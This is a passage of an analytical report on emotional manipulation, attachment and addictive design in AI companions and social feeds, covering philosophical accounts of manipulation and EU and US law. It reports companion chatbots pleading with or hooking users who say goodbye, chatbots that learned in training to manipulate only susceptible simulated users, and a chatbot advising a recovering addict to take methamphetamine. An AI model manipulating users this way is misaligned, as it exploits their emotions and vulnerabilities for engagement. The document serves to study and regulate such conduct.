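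Stein then argues that chatbots engage this system, as older technology didn't, because they talk back, simulate feelings, adapt to the user and never tire of anyone. The four-week British trial described earlier supports part of this, since people became more attached to warm chatbots than to cold ones even as they enjoyed them less. Stein also says that a companion never pushes back, but this goes too far, since companion apps objected to more than a third of the goodbyes in the farewell study.

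These bonds could then displace human ones. Stein thinks the main danger is that many people will come to prefer confiding in machines, rather than that a few will lose touch with reality. He calls this preference a "subclinical attachment disorder", meaning one too mild to diagnose. Ifländer and colleagues make the same argument more cautiously. Human relationships involve misunderstanding and repair, so someone used to a companion without friction might find people harder to tolerate.

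This is the most important premise and the least well supported. Neither the ChatGPT trial nor the British one established such an effect, and a month is too short to test a claim about how people form relationships over years. Also, if the diagnosis means preferring to confide in a machine, then anyone with that preference has the disorder by definition, and researchers would still have to show that it harms them.

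Stein's explanation of psychosis is more speculative, and he presents it as a hypothesis. When people talk, they constantly estimate what the other person feels and check their guesses against the other's face and voice. Stein calls this "mirror neuron activity", after brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. A chatbot has no feelings to estimate, so in his view hours of conversation exercise this system where no guess can be right or wrong, and it begins to break down. One reason to doubt this is that people also spend hours working out the feelings of characters in novels, who have no feelings either, and novels aren't known to cause psychosis. It may matter that a chatbot, unlike a novel, can say "I love you" to its user, but Stein would need to show that it does.

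Stein responds to the objection that children have always loved teddy bears. He says that a bear doesn't try to convince the child that it is real, and that it helps her learn to do without a parent for a while. He adds that a healthy child who has to choose between the bear and her mother always picks her mother. This is persuasive about teddy bears, but less so about the Tamagotchi, which simulated needs and inspired attachment, but which most owners eventually stopped using.

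A therapist commenting on the article raised the better objection that AI companions may be more a symptom of loneliness than its cause. Ifländer and colleagues cite a 2022 European survey in which 35% of people felt lonely at least some of the time. ChatGPT only appeared at the end of that year, so chatbots can't have caused much of this loneliness. The therapist did think that companions make the problem worse, and a company can exploit loneliness it didn't create.

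### Was it different before?

Advertisers and broadcasters were making money from people's emotions long before ranked feeds existed. In the 1920s the makers of Listerine sold mouthwash with advertisements about a woman who was "often a bridesmaid but never a bride", supposedly because of her breath. They found or invented an insecurity and offered to relieve it. Soap manufacturers sponsored American radio serials, whose listeners heard the same characters every weekday and grew fond of them. Goldhaber was describing television when he wrote about the illusion of attention.

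PBS had already announced a new economy some years ago, saying that the attention economy was shifting "into an Emotion Economy" because companies had learned to detect moods. *The Attention Economy*, an older guide for young people from the Center for Humane Technology, lists self-esteem and the fear of missing out among the things that social media controls, and explains that platforms promote emotional posts because they keep people scrolling. If emotion and the need to belong were part of the attention economy all along, the change looks smaller than the new name suggests. Ifländer and colleagues want researchers to treat emotional harm as a separate subject, but they accept that it often arises through the same mechanisms as attention capture.

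The same guide lists some real differences from older media. Everyone who opened a magazine saw the same advertisement, and the publisher had no precise record of how each reader responded. A platform chooses what to show each person and adjusts to how they respond. Chatbots differ further because they reply to the user. A listener in 1935 could be as devoted to the heroine of a serial as anyone is to an AI companion today, but the heroine didn't know the listener's name or ask how her hospital appointment had gone. So it's plausible that more people will become attached to chatbots, and more deeply. This doesn't show that companies have become more deliberate about targeting emotions, since the mouthwash company was already about as deliberate as possible.

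Companies' own measures are some evidence of their aims, and those that have become public mostly track attention. A 2016 email gives Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. In testimony cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Meta's finance chief linked the company's revenue to the number of users and how much they use its apps. A 2023 Instagram presentation in the same case found that teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete the app. Meta therefore has some commercial reason to reduce compulsive use, although the teenagers who struggled and stayed still count towards time spent.

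A company that wanted attachment for its own sake would probably track something like how much users would miss the product. Companion companies may have such measures, but they have had to disclose much less than Meta. A company can encourage attachment without measuring it, because attached users come back. If it optimises for return visits, it will end up favouring whatever made users attached.

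Growth in companion apps also would not show whether companies deliberately target emotional states more than before. More users would mean that more people could become attached, but the apps could become more or less manipulative whether or not the number of users grew. The Center for Humane Technology calls therapy and companionship the most common use of AI and refers to millions of users, but it gives no figures for how that number has changed. Its claim about the most common use also seems somewhat at odds with the study of ChatGPT conversations described earlier, in which a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

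### Do critics repeat the industry's sales pitch?

A company that sells advertisements wants its customers to think it can read people's minds, and sceptics suspect that critics who accuse it of doing so have believed its sales pitch. In the Center for Humane Technology's guide, for example, the writer Shoshana Zuboff says that every business has always wanted a guarantee that its advertisement will succeed, and that social media companies "sell certainty". Yet on most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, which may make for an excellent business but is far from certainty.

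Some of the evidence about intent has the same weakness. Wynn-Williams supported her account of emotional targeting with a marketing guide and a patent application, and companies describe their abilities as generously as they can in both kinds of document. LG's "large emotion model" sounds alarming partly because its sellers chose an impressive name. Sceptics also worry that critics who persuade the public that mood targeting works may help to sell it and distract from duller problems, such as how much data companies keep.

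This objection partly applies to internal documents too. A researcher who tells managers that the app delivers dopamine hits has usually measured clicks rather than dopamine, and may want the research to sound important.

Critics can reply that much of their evidence was never meant to impress advertisers, such as an employee telling a colleague that the company unfortunately can't confirm it doesn't target insecure people. Companies also have reasons to play down their power when speaking to a regulator or a court, so anyone who doubts their boasts should doubt their modest claims too. In 2017 Facebook shared research on young people's feelings with an advertiser and told the public that the research was only about how people express themselves.

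Critics can also point out that targeting can be objectionable even if it doesn't work well. A bad detector that raised sales by only 10% could still earn a company a lot, and the insecure teenagers in the example above would still see three times their share of the advertisements. Many people would also think it wrong to try to sell beauty products to a girl because she has just deleted a selfie, even if she doesn't buy any.

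The sceptics have the better case that platforms cannot steer people's emotions at will, and the small effects in the experiments on feeds support them. But critics argue more convincingly that companies have studied people's vulnerable moments and had commercial reasons to use what they learned. Neither argument shows whether companies target emotions more than before, because a company could have been trying just as hard, with the same modest success, since it began.

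### What would show an increase

To show that emotional targeting has increased, researchers would need to measure it the same way over several years. Counting patents or news stories isn't enough, because patents can increase when companies patent more of everything, and news stories can increase when journalists become interested in the topic.

The platforms' own records would be the most direct evidence. A regulator could ask how much advertising revenue came each year from products that use mood, and how often the company's A/B tests used a feeling or a bond as the measure of success. If companies are optimising only for use, they might have run no such tests in any year, and any growth in emotional harm would be a by-product.

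Outside researchers could test for targeting by comparing the advertisements shown to matched accounts. They would tell a chatbot from half the accounts that they had lost their job and felt worthless, and from the other half that they had left their job and felt wonderful. Both groups would discuss the same subject because otherwise a difference in advertisements might reflect the topic and not the mood. If 10% of the advertisements shown to the cheerful accounts were for beauty or dieting products, researchers would need roughly 3,800 advertisements in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 12%, and more if the same few advertisements kept appearing. One round would show whether mood affects which advertisements appear, and repeating it every year would show whether the effect was growing.

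To measure attachment, researchers could ask a representative sample of the public each year whether they use a chatbot for company, how they would feel if they lost it, and whom they last confided in. The last question would test Stein's claim about displacement if the survey also followed some of the same people from year to year. Otherwise, a rise in confiding in chatbots might only mean that lonely people had found something to talk to.

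The closest thing to trend data so far is the British trial team's estimate that new chatbot models had been getting warmer up to 2025. The estimate covers the models' behaviour, not their makers' intentions, but it does apply the same measure to models from different years. Researchers could easily repeat the farewell study every year by sending the same goodbyes to the same six apps and counting how many replies try to stop the user from leaving.

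## When does emotional influence count as manipulation?

An appeal to emotion isn't manipulative just because it is emotional. A nurse who frightens a man with chest pains into calling an ambulance uses his fear to influence him, and he will probably be grateful. Philosophers mostly agree that manipulation is neither rational persuasion nor force, but they disagree about what else it involves. Some accounts treat a feed that promotes whatever people respond to as a clear case of manipulation, while others say it can't manipulate anyone unless somebody meant it to.

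The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes the question of what manipulation is from that of when it is wrong. In everyday speech, "manipulation" is a criticism, but some philosophers use the word neutrally, so they can call an act manipulative and still think it permissible.

### Five accounts of manipulation

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly steering someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. The influence is covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Covertness distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both open. A mugger, for example, needs the victim to notice the knife. The definition also explains what would be wrong with showing a girl an advertisement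 for concealer because she has just deleted a selfie. She would not know why it appeared at that moment.

Some manipulation is obvious to the person being manipulated. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father who thinks New York is too dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes there on holiday. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk also imagines Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter promotes posts that stir up hostility. She knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke an emotional reaction from her, but she still ends up resenting the left.

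Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use guilt openly have usually tried to hide it and failed, so they have only attempted manipulation. That doesn't seem to fit the father, who isn't hiding anything. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would cease whenever the victim noticed it, which would make preventing it partly the victim's job. Governments might conclude that they should teach people to spot tricks and leave the companies alone. But awareness sometimes helps. In the farewell experiments, curiosity was less likely to keep people talking when they suspected manipulation.

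*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) focuses on what the manipulator is trying to do. Noggle compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should be appropriate to the situation. On this account, someone manipulates another person by trying to move one of these levers away from what the manipulator considers its ideal setting. Iago does this in *Othello* when he uses a misplaced handkerchief to make Othello jealous of a faithful wife, and so does someone who waves a cigarette at a friend who is trying to quit smoking.

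For Noggle, whether an act is manipulative depends on the manipulator's own beliefs, just as a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is therefore not manipulating anyone, although Noggle thinks he may be doing something worse. By the same reasoning, a product manager who believed that every extra hour online was good for people couldn't manipulate them into staying online longer, even if the extra time made them miserable.

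Peer pressure is another difficulty for this account. A boy who smokes because his friends will otherwise mock him may be making no mistake about them. Noggle replied in 2025 that such pressure works through akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement), and that akrasia is also a mistake. But someone who gives in to nagging may have sensibly decided that giving in is worth it for the peace and quiet.

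Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The best example is the subliminal advertisement as popularly imagined, which makes people buy a drink without knowing they saw anything. Taken literally, the idea excludes most real manipulation, because people usually do think before they act, as the daughter in Barnhill's example does before cancelling her holiday. If "bypassing reason" covers every non-rational influence, it includes far too much, such as dressing smartly for an interview or putting a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet.

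Some philosophers instead describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In a 1986 book on medical consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with her. Sulking and emotional blackmail fit this account, but Iago's manipulation of Othello doesn't, because he puts no pressure on him. Most of its defenders therefore claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Even that may be too broad, since a landlord who openly says the rent will go up on Friday is applying pressure but not obviously manipulating anyone.

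Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator, M, meets two conditions:

1. M wants a person to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring it about.
2. M disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk later changed "careless" to "indifferent", explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the old word suggested laziness, although many manipulators plan meticulously. They can care a great deal about whether the method works, as a company does when it A/B tests a page without asking why people click.

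But the account also covers a mother who gets her toddler into a coat by pretending the sleeves are tunnels. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate young children and suspects that this is often permissible. On this account, calling something manipulation does not show that there is anything wrong with it.

### When an emotion fits the facts

Fear, guilt and anger can be reasonable responses. Ifländer and colleagues point out that researchers now regard emotions as central to reasoning and not just a source of bias, because emotions help people notice what matters and form values. For example, someone who felt no fear at an approaching tornado would be reasoning worse than someone who did.

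Noggle describes two ways an emotion can go wrong. It may rest on a false belief, as Othello's jealousy does, or it may be the wrong emotion for the facts. In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Peter has reason to be sad, but Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make Peter angry with her.

An emotion can also fit the facts and still have no bearing on the decision. Jill is worried, with good reason, that her employer is about to lay people off. While she and Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the possible layoffs so that she will be too anxious to argue. Emotional targeting can work the same way. An app that offered a discount on a game to people who had just written about losing their jobs wouldn't need to tell them anything false or create any new anxiety.

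A feed can distort emotion even if everything in it is true. Suppose it shows someone 20 real injustices a day, chosen because they get replies. Anger may be the right response to each, but together they can take up far more of the person's attention than they deserve, or make such events seem more common than they are.

By the same test, guilt at leaving a chatbot doesn't fit if the chatbot has no feelings to hurt, because the user hasn't wronged it by saying goodbye. Guilt is much easier to justify when someone leaves a friend who has cooked them dinner.

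Nobody has a formula for deciding which emotions fit a situation. Noggle admits that reasonable people often disagree about whether one calls for anger or just annoyance, which is partly why the 1996 account relies on the manipulator's own opinion. In Barnhill's example, the father sincerely thinks his daughter ought to feel extremely guilty, so on Noggle's account he isn't manipulating her, but Klenk thinks he clearly is.

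### Six cases

The table below applies all the accounts to the same examples, which makes their differences easier to see. The charity's photograph is true and typical of the people it helps. The friend only wants company. No one at the company that runs the feed wants users to be angry. The companion's user likes the story and knows that the software isn't lonely.

| Case | Hidden influence | Departure from norms | Bypassing reason | Pressure | Carelessness |
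|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity appeal with a true photograph | No | No | Only if every appeal to emotion does | No | Only if the charity cares just about what works |
| Horror film | No | Yes, taken literally | In the jump scares | No | Yes |
| Friend who says "stay" | No | No | No | Slight | No |
| Ranked feed that amplifies anger unintentionally | No, without intent | No, without intent | Possibly | No | Yes |
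| App's "before you go" hook | If the company hides its purpose | If the company knows it isn't worth staying for | Partly | Slight | If the company keeps it just because it works |
| Companion that claims to be lonely | No | Yes, taken literally | No | Only if leaving becomes costly | Yes |

The charity is the easiest to clear of manipulation. Noggle considers someone who vividly describes starving children so that the listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves, and classes this as moral persuasion. The charity's picture would be manipulative, though, if it showed the only starving child in a well-fed village. On Klenk's account, the answer also depends on how the charity chose the picture. If it wanted to show donors why their money was needed, it was revealing a reason. But if it tested 50 pictures and would have used one of a kitten had that raised more money, it was manipulating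 donors, even if it ended up choosing the same photograph.

Read literally, a definition of manipulation as an attempt to produce inappropriate emotions can cover too much. The director of a horror film tries to frighten people who are perfectly safe, which seems to meet the definition. One reply is that the fear fits what is happening in the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead suggests that playing on emotions in drama is manipulation, but of a kind that isn't wrong. The same defence can apply to the lonely companion for as long as the user treats it as fiction.

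By saying "stay", the friend gives the other person a real reason to stay, because the friend would enjoy their company. If the friend then sulks to give that wish more weight than it deserves, this counts as manipulation under both Noggle's account and the pressure account.

When a chatbot tries to hold a user's attention by saying there is "one more thing", whether this counts as manipulation depends heavily on facts about the company. The user can see that the chatbot is holding something back, but may not know that the company kept the line because it prolongs conversations. It also matters whether there is anything worth hearing, since someone with useful news would usually just tell it without announcing it first.

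The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that no definition will sort such cases neatly. On this view, manipulation is a matter of degree, and an influence is more manipulative the more it resembles operating a person like a machine. Exploiting someone's weaknesses, hiding how the influence works and having effects the person doesn't want all make an influence more manipulative, but none is essential. That seems right about the hook, which can become worse bit by bit as a company learns more about why it works. But this view gives little guidance to a designer deciding what to avoid or a user deciding whether to complain.

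### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

The accounts disagree most about the ranked feed, because the anger it spreads may not be anyone's goal. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) examine incentives, intent, covertness and harm, all of which might matter in such a case. They find problems with each, so they don't combine them into a definition.

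A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can represent this as a chain of causes:

choice of post → user's feelings → user's reply → reward.

If the chain passes through the user's feelings, the system can gain by changing them, though it may have too little data to learn how. The incentive also depends on how far ahead the system is trained to optimise. Making someone more irritable next month might benefit a feed trained on months of engagement, but not one that optimises only the next click, although that feed may still do it by accident. Carroll and colleagues therefore worry about platforms switching to long-term measures, even though platforms began switching partly to reduce clickbait. They add that a company may also push a short-term system in this direction if it keeps retraining the system and choosing the most profitable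 version.

Intent is harder to define for software. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how that behaviour affects its objective. They want to distinguish a systematic pattern from chance, and do not claim that the software has a mind. Under one test they discuss, by Hal Ashton, the system must have had alternatives, been able to observe the result, foreseen that its action would cause that result, and benefited from it.

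Under Ashton's test, a typical feed might count as intending the replies its posts get, because it could have shown other posts, and it predicts, observes and benefits from replies. But it doesn't observe anger, so it doesn't intend the anger that produced those replies unless something inside the software represents anger. The chatbots that learned to manipulate a small group of simulated users, while behaving normally with everyone else, come closer to intending manipulation, because their behaviour varied systematically with how susceptible the user seemed.

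Leaving intent out of the definition can make it too broad. A system that tries random actions during training might once do something covert and harmful that also happened to raise its reward. Carroll and colleagues think this shouldn't count as manipulation, because it was an accident.

They do think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and willingly accept it, and coercion if people know about it but don't accept it. This is the weakest part of their analysis, because they also describe coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, and Marianne can close Twitter whenever she likes. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treat covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but point to guilt trips as a case where relying on it backfires. It is also unclear what has to be hidden, since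 most people know that software chooses the posts they see but few know what it is trained to predict.

Judging whether a feed harmed someone requires an account of what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the comparison should be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. People who left Facebook felt slightly better, while experiments that only changed the ranking found no detectable effect on well-being, so whether a feed counts as harmful could depend on the comparison.

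Later writers have mostly tried either to define manipulation without requiring intent or to find the intent in people. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, considers testing software that automatically installs whichever website design performs best. The website's owner may only want more sales, and never learn that the chosen design makes it exhausting to cancel a subscription. On Noggle's account, this is not manipulation, because nobody was trying to lead customers astray. Klenk thinks the owner still acts manipulatively by being indifferent to how the design works. The design may also be manipulative in itself, if its function is to produce a behaviour rather than to reveal reasons for it.

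This solves the problem of intent but creates another, because a language model's basic function is to predict text, not to reveal reasons. Klenk concedes that all generative AI might then count as manipulative, which would make the label useless. One possible test is to compare what the system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. The two might be identical for a recipe but would probably differ for a chatbot's goodbye.

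*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes looking for intent in the designers, the users or the purpose of the product. If none is found, one can ask whether the effect was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases. Some philosophers take a similar view of people. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only want a result and be reckless about how to get it. Others say that software manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is merely "manipulation-like".

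Recklessness seems the most useful standard for companies, because it doesn't require anyone to settle whether software has intentions. Under this standard, the verdict can also change over time. When Facebook first gave angry reactions extra weight, it could say it hadn't expected this to promote harmful posts, but not after its own data scientists had confirmed the pattern. On this view, the formula was manipulative for as long as Facebook knew its effect and kept using it, even if no one there wanted users to be angry.

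### Does consent make a difference?

People can agree to have their feelings or habits influenced. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. If gentler reminders haven't worked, a person might choose a health app that scolds them for ordering a pizza. Klenk leaves open whether such an arrangement is legitimate. It seems legitimate if the user knows roughly what the app will do and can easily turn it off.

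Most users of feeds and companions have not agreed to that much. Someone who buys a ticket for a horror film knows fairly exactly what they are agreeing to, whereas someone who accepts a company's terms of service does not. Even the filmgoer has agreed only to be frightened for two hours, not to be frightened into joining the cinema's loyalty scheme.

People must also be able to withdraw consent, which is why the moment of goodbye matters. A user who enjoys a companion's loneliness as part of a story may have agreed to every sad message so far. But if the companion pleads when the user says goodbye, it can interfere with the user's decision to stop. Earlier consent can't easily justify that, unless the user specifically wanted a companion that makes it hard to leave. A well-designed companion could let the user step out of the story, as actors do when someone is hurt on stage.

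Medical ethicists commonly hold that manipulated consent isn't valid, so a company can't defend a manipulative design by pointing to consent it obtained through that design. For example, someone might agree to nightly messages from a companion app only because it had made them feel guilty for being away.

### How manipulation differs from addiction

Manipulation is a way of influencing someone, while addiction is a condition in which a person has lost much of their control over doing something and continues despite the harm. Either can occur without the other. A swindler who tricks a widow once has manipulated her without making her addicted. Customers may be addicted to whisky sold in a plain bottle with an honest warning, even though the distiller has never manipulated them.

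They can also occur together. Klenk discusses a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which two colleagues are competing for a promotion and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises being drunk, and he is open about his reasons. She relapses and loses the promotion. He has manipulated her by exploiting an addiction she already had, and his openness doesn't make it any better.

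De Freitas and colleagues relate the farewell tactics they studied to the debate about addiction. They suggest that the tactics can produce behaviour similar to addiction without the usual rewards, by keeping people in an app after they have tried to leave. The comparison is loose, because staying a little longer to hear "one more thing" is not an addiction. Evidence of addiction would have to show that people repeatedly failed to cut down over weeks or months, and that their use was hurting them.

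Strong habits aren't evidence of manipulation, since people can form them with a word game as well as with an AI companion.

The two problems also need different remedies. A company can fix a manipulative farewell by letting the user leave, which will help even someone who has used the app only once. A polite goodbye may do little for someone who can't stop using the app, because the difficulty begins when they pick up the phone again. They may need limits on use, or help with whatever made the app important to them.

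### Can harmless or welcome influence be manipulative?

Most philosophers think manipulation can be harmless, or even help the person it is used on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, until a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Few people would condemn the friend. But an honest way to help her would have been better, if there was one, which suggests that the manipulation counted against what the friend did, even though other considerations outweighed it.

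Philosophers give different accounts of what is wrong with manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes the harm in the process of manipulation from any harm in its results. A person steered towards a good choice may still have lost the chance to make it for their own reasons. Claudia Mills argues that manipulation is disrespectful because the manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" and will use a bad reason as readily as a good one if it moves the person. Her description also fits an A/B test that measures only clicks, even when the winning version happens to be good for people.

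Others doubt that manipulation is wrong in itself. Sarah Buss argues that it usually leaves people free to make their own choices, and that falling in love may require some of it. Cohen thinks that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because people constantly use small non-rational influences to put each other at ease. Sophie Gibert argues that it is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If they are right, condemning a companion for manipulating its users would also require showing that it deceived them, invaded their privacy or wronged them in some other way.

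Whether users welcome an influence is good but not conclusive evidence of whether it is acceptable. Ifländer and colleagues worry that people's emotions can be reshaped without their noticing, and compare this to the way people with few options can come to want only what they can get. But it is dangerous to tell contented adults that their feelings aren't really their own, and critics who do so should have evidence beyond their disapproval of what those adults enjoy.

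Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand how they want a system to affect them, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. It would also help to tell them how the system influenced them before asking the second question. Susser and colleagues observe that people who discover they have been manipulated feel "played". Most people who learn how a horror film's editor made them jump don't feel that way. A user who enjoys a companion's stories of loneliness might not feel played on learning that a language model wrote them, but might on learning that the company had tested 20 versions of the story and kept the one after which the fewest people cancelled.

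## How do laws and courts treat emotional manipulation and addictive design?

Laws and court cases mostly deal with how products hold attention, because regulators can easily name features such as autoplay and endless scrolling and check whether an app has them. Rules about emotion are harder to write. Rules against manipulation usually require proof that a practice distorted someone's decision, and sometimes proof that serious harm was likely. Most measures that name emotional dependence are recent and concern AI companions, and the main European one is still a proposal.

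### The EU AI Act's bans on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans two kinds of harmful influence, and both bans have applied since February 2025. Under the first, a regulator has to establish four things:

1. An AI system uses "subliminal techniques" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
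3. People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. Loneliness and grief are not listed. A regulator could argue that isolation is a social situation, although the examples in the Act's preamble are people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities.

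Both bans are about exploiting people, and neither mentions attention. The requirement of significant harm excludes most of what companies do to keep people using a product. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, regulators would have to assess addictive designs case by case against this "high threshold". A chatbot that keeps someone for another 82 seconds by announcing "one more thing" would almost certainly fall below it. One that advised a recovering addict to take methamphetamine, as a chatbot did in a simulation, would be much more likely to meet it.

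The Act partly avoids the philosophers' problem of whether software can have intentions, because an effect is enough, although the word "purposefully" seems to bring the problem back. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines, published in February 2025, accept that the ban can cover a system that nobody meant to be manipulative, such as one that learned to manipulate from human feedback. They also say that a companion app could cause significant harm by making users emotionally dependent. But Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that the Act's drafters did not have people's relationships with chatbots in mind.

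A separate rule bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A regulator doesn't have to prove harm or an attempt to influence anyone. However, the guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. An employer may not use a camera to detect which staff are unhappy, but this rule doesn't stop the employer from using software to detect unhappiness in the wording of their emails. The rule also doesn't apply to a phone at home, where a feed or a shopping app would be most likely to use such technology.

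### Addictive design under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to physical and mental well-being. The Commission has to show that a platform assessed a risk inadequately or did too little to reduce it, but doesn't have to identify a particular person whom the platform manipulated.

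In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke these rules. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, according to 张 (2026), *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*, a Chinese newspaper article on the EU's campaign. All four features hold attention, and they would work in much the same way on content with little emotional charge, such as chess puzzles. The finding is not a final decision, and TikTok can contest it.

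The Commission has also opened proceedings against the shopping site Shein. The case concerns points and similar rewards for activity, and whether the company did enough to reduce the risks (Isola, 2026, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*).

According to a policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026), the DSA does not specifically address addictive design, and its provisions on systemic risk and dark patterns give consumers no concrete rights against platforms. Someone who can't stop scrolling therefore can't use those provisions to demand a different feed, though a Commission case may help them years later.

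*Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), argues that a company may also break EU privacy law if its addictive features process personal data unfairly or without valid consent. That could apply to a feed that uses someone's late-night viewing history to keep them awake. But the breach would be in how the company used the data, so the same feature might be lawful if it used no personal data.

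### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. The Commission says it conceived the 2005 law for a market that "pre-dated the data and attention economy". The proposal has separate rules on holding users' attention and on manipulating them. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it before it becomes law.

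Article 17, the rule on attention, covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI, among other features (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). Adults would be able to turn off features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The foreseeability test resembles the standard of recklessness that some philosophers favour, since a company can't escape it by saying that it only wanted more clicks. According to 张, the draft also covers AI that simulates a human relationship to encourage people to keep talking, which makes Article 17 partly a rule about emotion, although the remedy is still the option to turn the feature off.

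Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks an off switch leaves too much of the work to users. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default but decided against it, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off unless people chose them. Domínguez de Olazábal expects a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing so tedious that people blamed the law.

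The comparison is persuasive because defaults matter most to the people Article 17 is supposed to help. Someone who can't put the phone down at 2 a.m. is not in a good position to look through the settings. But turning autoplay off by default would also remove it for people who like it, many of whom would never find the setting to turn it back on.

The rule on manipulation is broader. Article 10 would forbid any trader from running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). An annex lists ten practices that would be illegal in every case, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The DSA has a similar ban, but it covers only platforms and has large exceptions.

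*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal defines continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law protects such decisions, so a company could break it by manipulating someone into staying in an app, even if the person bought nothing. An AI companion's plea to a user who has said goodbye is an attempt to change that kind of decision. It is uncertain whether a court applying these rules would treat a sentence in a chat as part of an "interface", or one plea as a "repeated" attempt.

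The proposal offers less protection to people in a vulnerable emotional state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would let a court judge a practice by its effect on people who are vulnerable because they are disabled, very young or old, or easily taken in, or because something serious enough to cloud their judgement has happened to them. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that exhaustion, distress and loneliness can also change how people respond to commercial pressure. A recent bereavement would probably be serious enough to qualify, but an ordinary lonely evening might not be, even though that may well be when most users turn to companion apps.

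The Commission also left out a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, which its impact assessment had preferred and which would have addressed emotional targeting. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the article on advertising restricts only the profiling of minors and the use of especially sensitive data, such as health records. Advertising concealer to an adult who has just deleted a selfie doesn't clearly fall under either restriction.

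The impact assessment estimates that the whole package would benefit consumers by €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time, and cost businesses €678 million a year. Without lost time, the estimated benefit is €88.4 billion between 2025 and 2035, or €8 billion to €9 billion a year if spread evenly. More than a third of the annual benefit therefore seems to come from the value placed on time. Estimating that value depends on deciding which hours people would rather have spent differently, and viewing data can't show that.

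### Rules for AI companions

Lawmakers have been more willing to mention emotion when writing about AI companions. The table compares four measures, two of which are American laws in force.

| Measure | Date | Main duties | Does it restrict emotional influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's law on AI companions | In force since November 2025 | Remind users that they are not talking to a human, at least every three hours in a long conversation; respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | No, though its definition of a companion mentions asking emotional questions unprompted |
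| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Disclose the AI where people might be misled; remind known minors every three hours to take a break; respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | No |
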